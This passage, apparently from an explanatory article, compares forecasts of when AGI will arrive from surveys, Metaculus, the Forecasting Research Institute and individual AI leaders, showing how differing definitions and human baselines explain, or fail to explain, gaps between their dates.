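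Their own proposal also needs a human baseline, because it requires AI to surpass people at every human task. They leave open which other tasks are useful enough to count.

### What each forecast counts

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of a question can change the answer. In 2023, AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median answer was 2116.

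Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The first, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a Turing test, answer questions that need common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The second, on the "first general AI system", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on exam questions in many subjects, program well and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026 the median date was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

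The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requiring AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

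Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can. According to Rediff, he said in February 2026 that AGI was five to eight years away. The table lists these forecasts alongside Shane Legg's and those for two of AI Futures' milestones.

| Forecast | Abilities counted | Human baseline | Rule for combining them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, Superhuman AI Researcher (November 2026) | Programming and research taste | A company's programmers and the best human researcher | Both required | 2027 |
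| Legg, "minimal AGI" | Cognitive tasks that people typically do | Most people | All typical tasks | 2028 |
| AI Futures, Automated Coder (April 2026) | Programming | A company's whole software staff | Only one occupation | Mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the forecaster |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Conversation, common sense, school mathematics and a video game | Pass marks, partly based on people | All four, in one system | August 2028 |
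| Hassabis, AGI | Cognitive tasks | People in general | Nearly all tasks | 2031 to 2034 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Conversation, exam questions, programming and assembling a model car | Pass marks, partly based on people | All four, in one system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, every task (2023) | All tasks, including physical ones | Human workers, at lower cost | Every task | 2047 |
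| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Mainly non-physical occupations | A professional at the 90th percentile | Every occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, every occupation (2023) | All occupations | Human workers, at lower cost | Every occupation | 2116 |

Nearly all of these definitions require success at everything on a list, and none uses an average, so a longer list can only delay the date. For the harder Metaculus question, AI may well pass the model car test last, since robots are still far behind people at physical work. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in reasoning but slow progress in robotics would give a late date for that question and an early one for Legg's minimal AGI.

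The Metaculus dates also depend on someone showing that one system can pass all four tests. Developers have little reason to train a new model on an old video game, so a system might be able to do everything on the weaker list for some time before the question resolves.

### Which forecasts really conflict

Two forecasts can have different dates without conflicting if they are about different events. They do conflict if the harder event has the earlier date. If event A cannot happen unless event B has also happened, then

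P(A by a given year) ≤ P(B by that year),

so the median date for A cannot be earlier than the median date for B.

The two results of the AI Impacts survey fail this test. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be 2047 or earlier, but it is 2116, 69 years later. The definitions are too similar to explain this gap. Perhaps respondents asked about occupations thought of surgeons and teachers, while those asked about tasks thought of smaller pieces of work. Whatever the reason, a planner should not treat 2116 as the forecast for a kind of AI that is harder to build.

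By contrast, Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are compatible, although they seem to differ. Legg expects AI that covers the whole range of human thought three to six years after minimal AGI. That would be between 2031 and 2034, the same range that Hassabis gives for AGI. The two Metaculus dates are also compatible, because the later one is for a harder set of tests.

Legg's date of 2028 is 22 years earlier than the 2050 forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but their definition of AGI is closer to his broader kind. If the two are about equally hard to achieve, Legg's two dates imply that the stricter definition accounts for three to six years of the gap, and disagreement about the pace of progress accounts for the other 16 to 19. The disagreement is slightly larger than this, because the experts' date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80 per cent chance that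 it does and, if so, an even chance of arrival by 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent.

The experts' forecast also conflicts with the 2047 date that researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey. Machines that did every task better than human workers would come close to meeting the institute's definition and could also do physical work. Yet the experts give a later date for what looks like the easier event, even though they answered three years later and had seen AI improve faster than many people expected. The different baselines may explain a little of this, since beating an ordinary worker is easier than beating one at the 90th percentile. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

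AI Futures' forecast for 2027 and the experts' forecast for 2050 could in principle both be right, since an AI could surpass every AI researcher in 2027 and still be worse than good lawyers or social workers until 2050. But AI Futures would find this very surprising, because it expects automated research to speed up progress in everything else. The two groups disagree about what happens after AI can do AI research, and they could test this by forecasting the time between that milestone and the institute's.

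Comparing answers to the same question over time removes the effect of differing definitions. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts survey's median date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and its median date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Futures also moved its dates earlier. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do everything an Automated Coder does, yet the group's November date for the researcher is earlier than its April dates for the coder. The forecasters must have come to expect faster progress during those seven months.

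Many of the arguments about Astra are about definitions. One AI could meet Huang's standard of a billion-dollar app and still fail Marcus's ten tasks, and Huang concedes that today's agents could not build a company like his. Brockman's and Mollick's definitions are closer, because both concern intellectual work on a computer. They disagree about whether AI can already do nearly all of that work to a human standard. Giving experts and AI the same assignments could test this.

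Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027, which made their disagreement one about how quickly AI will progress.
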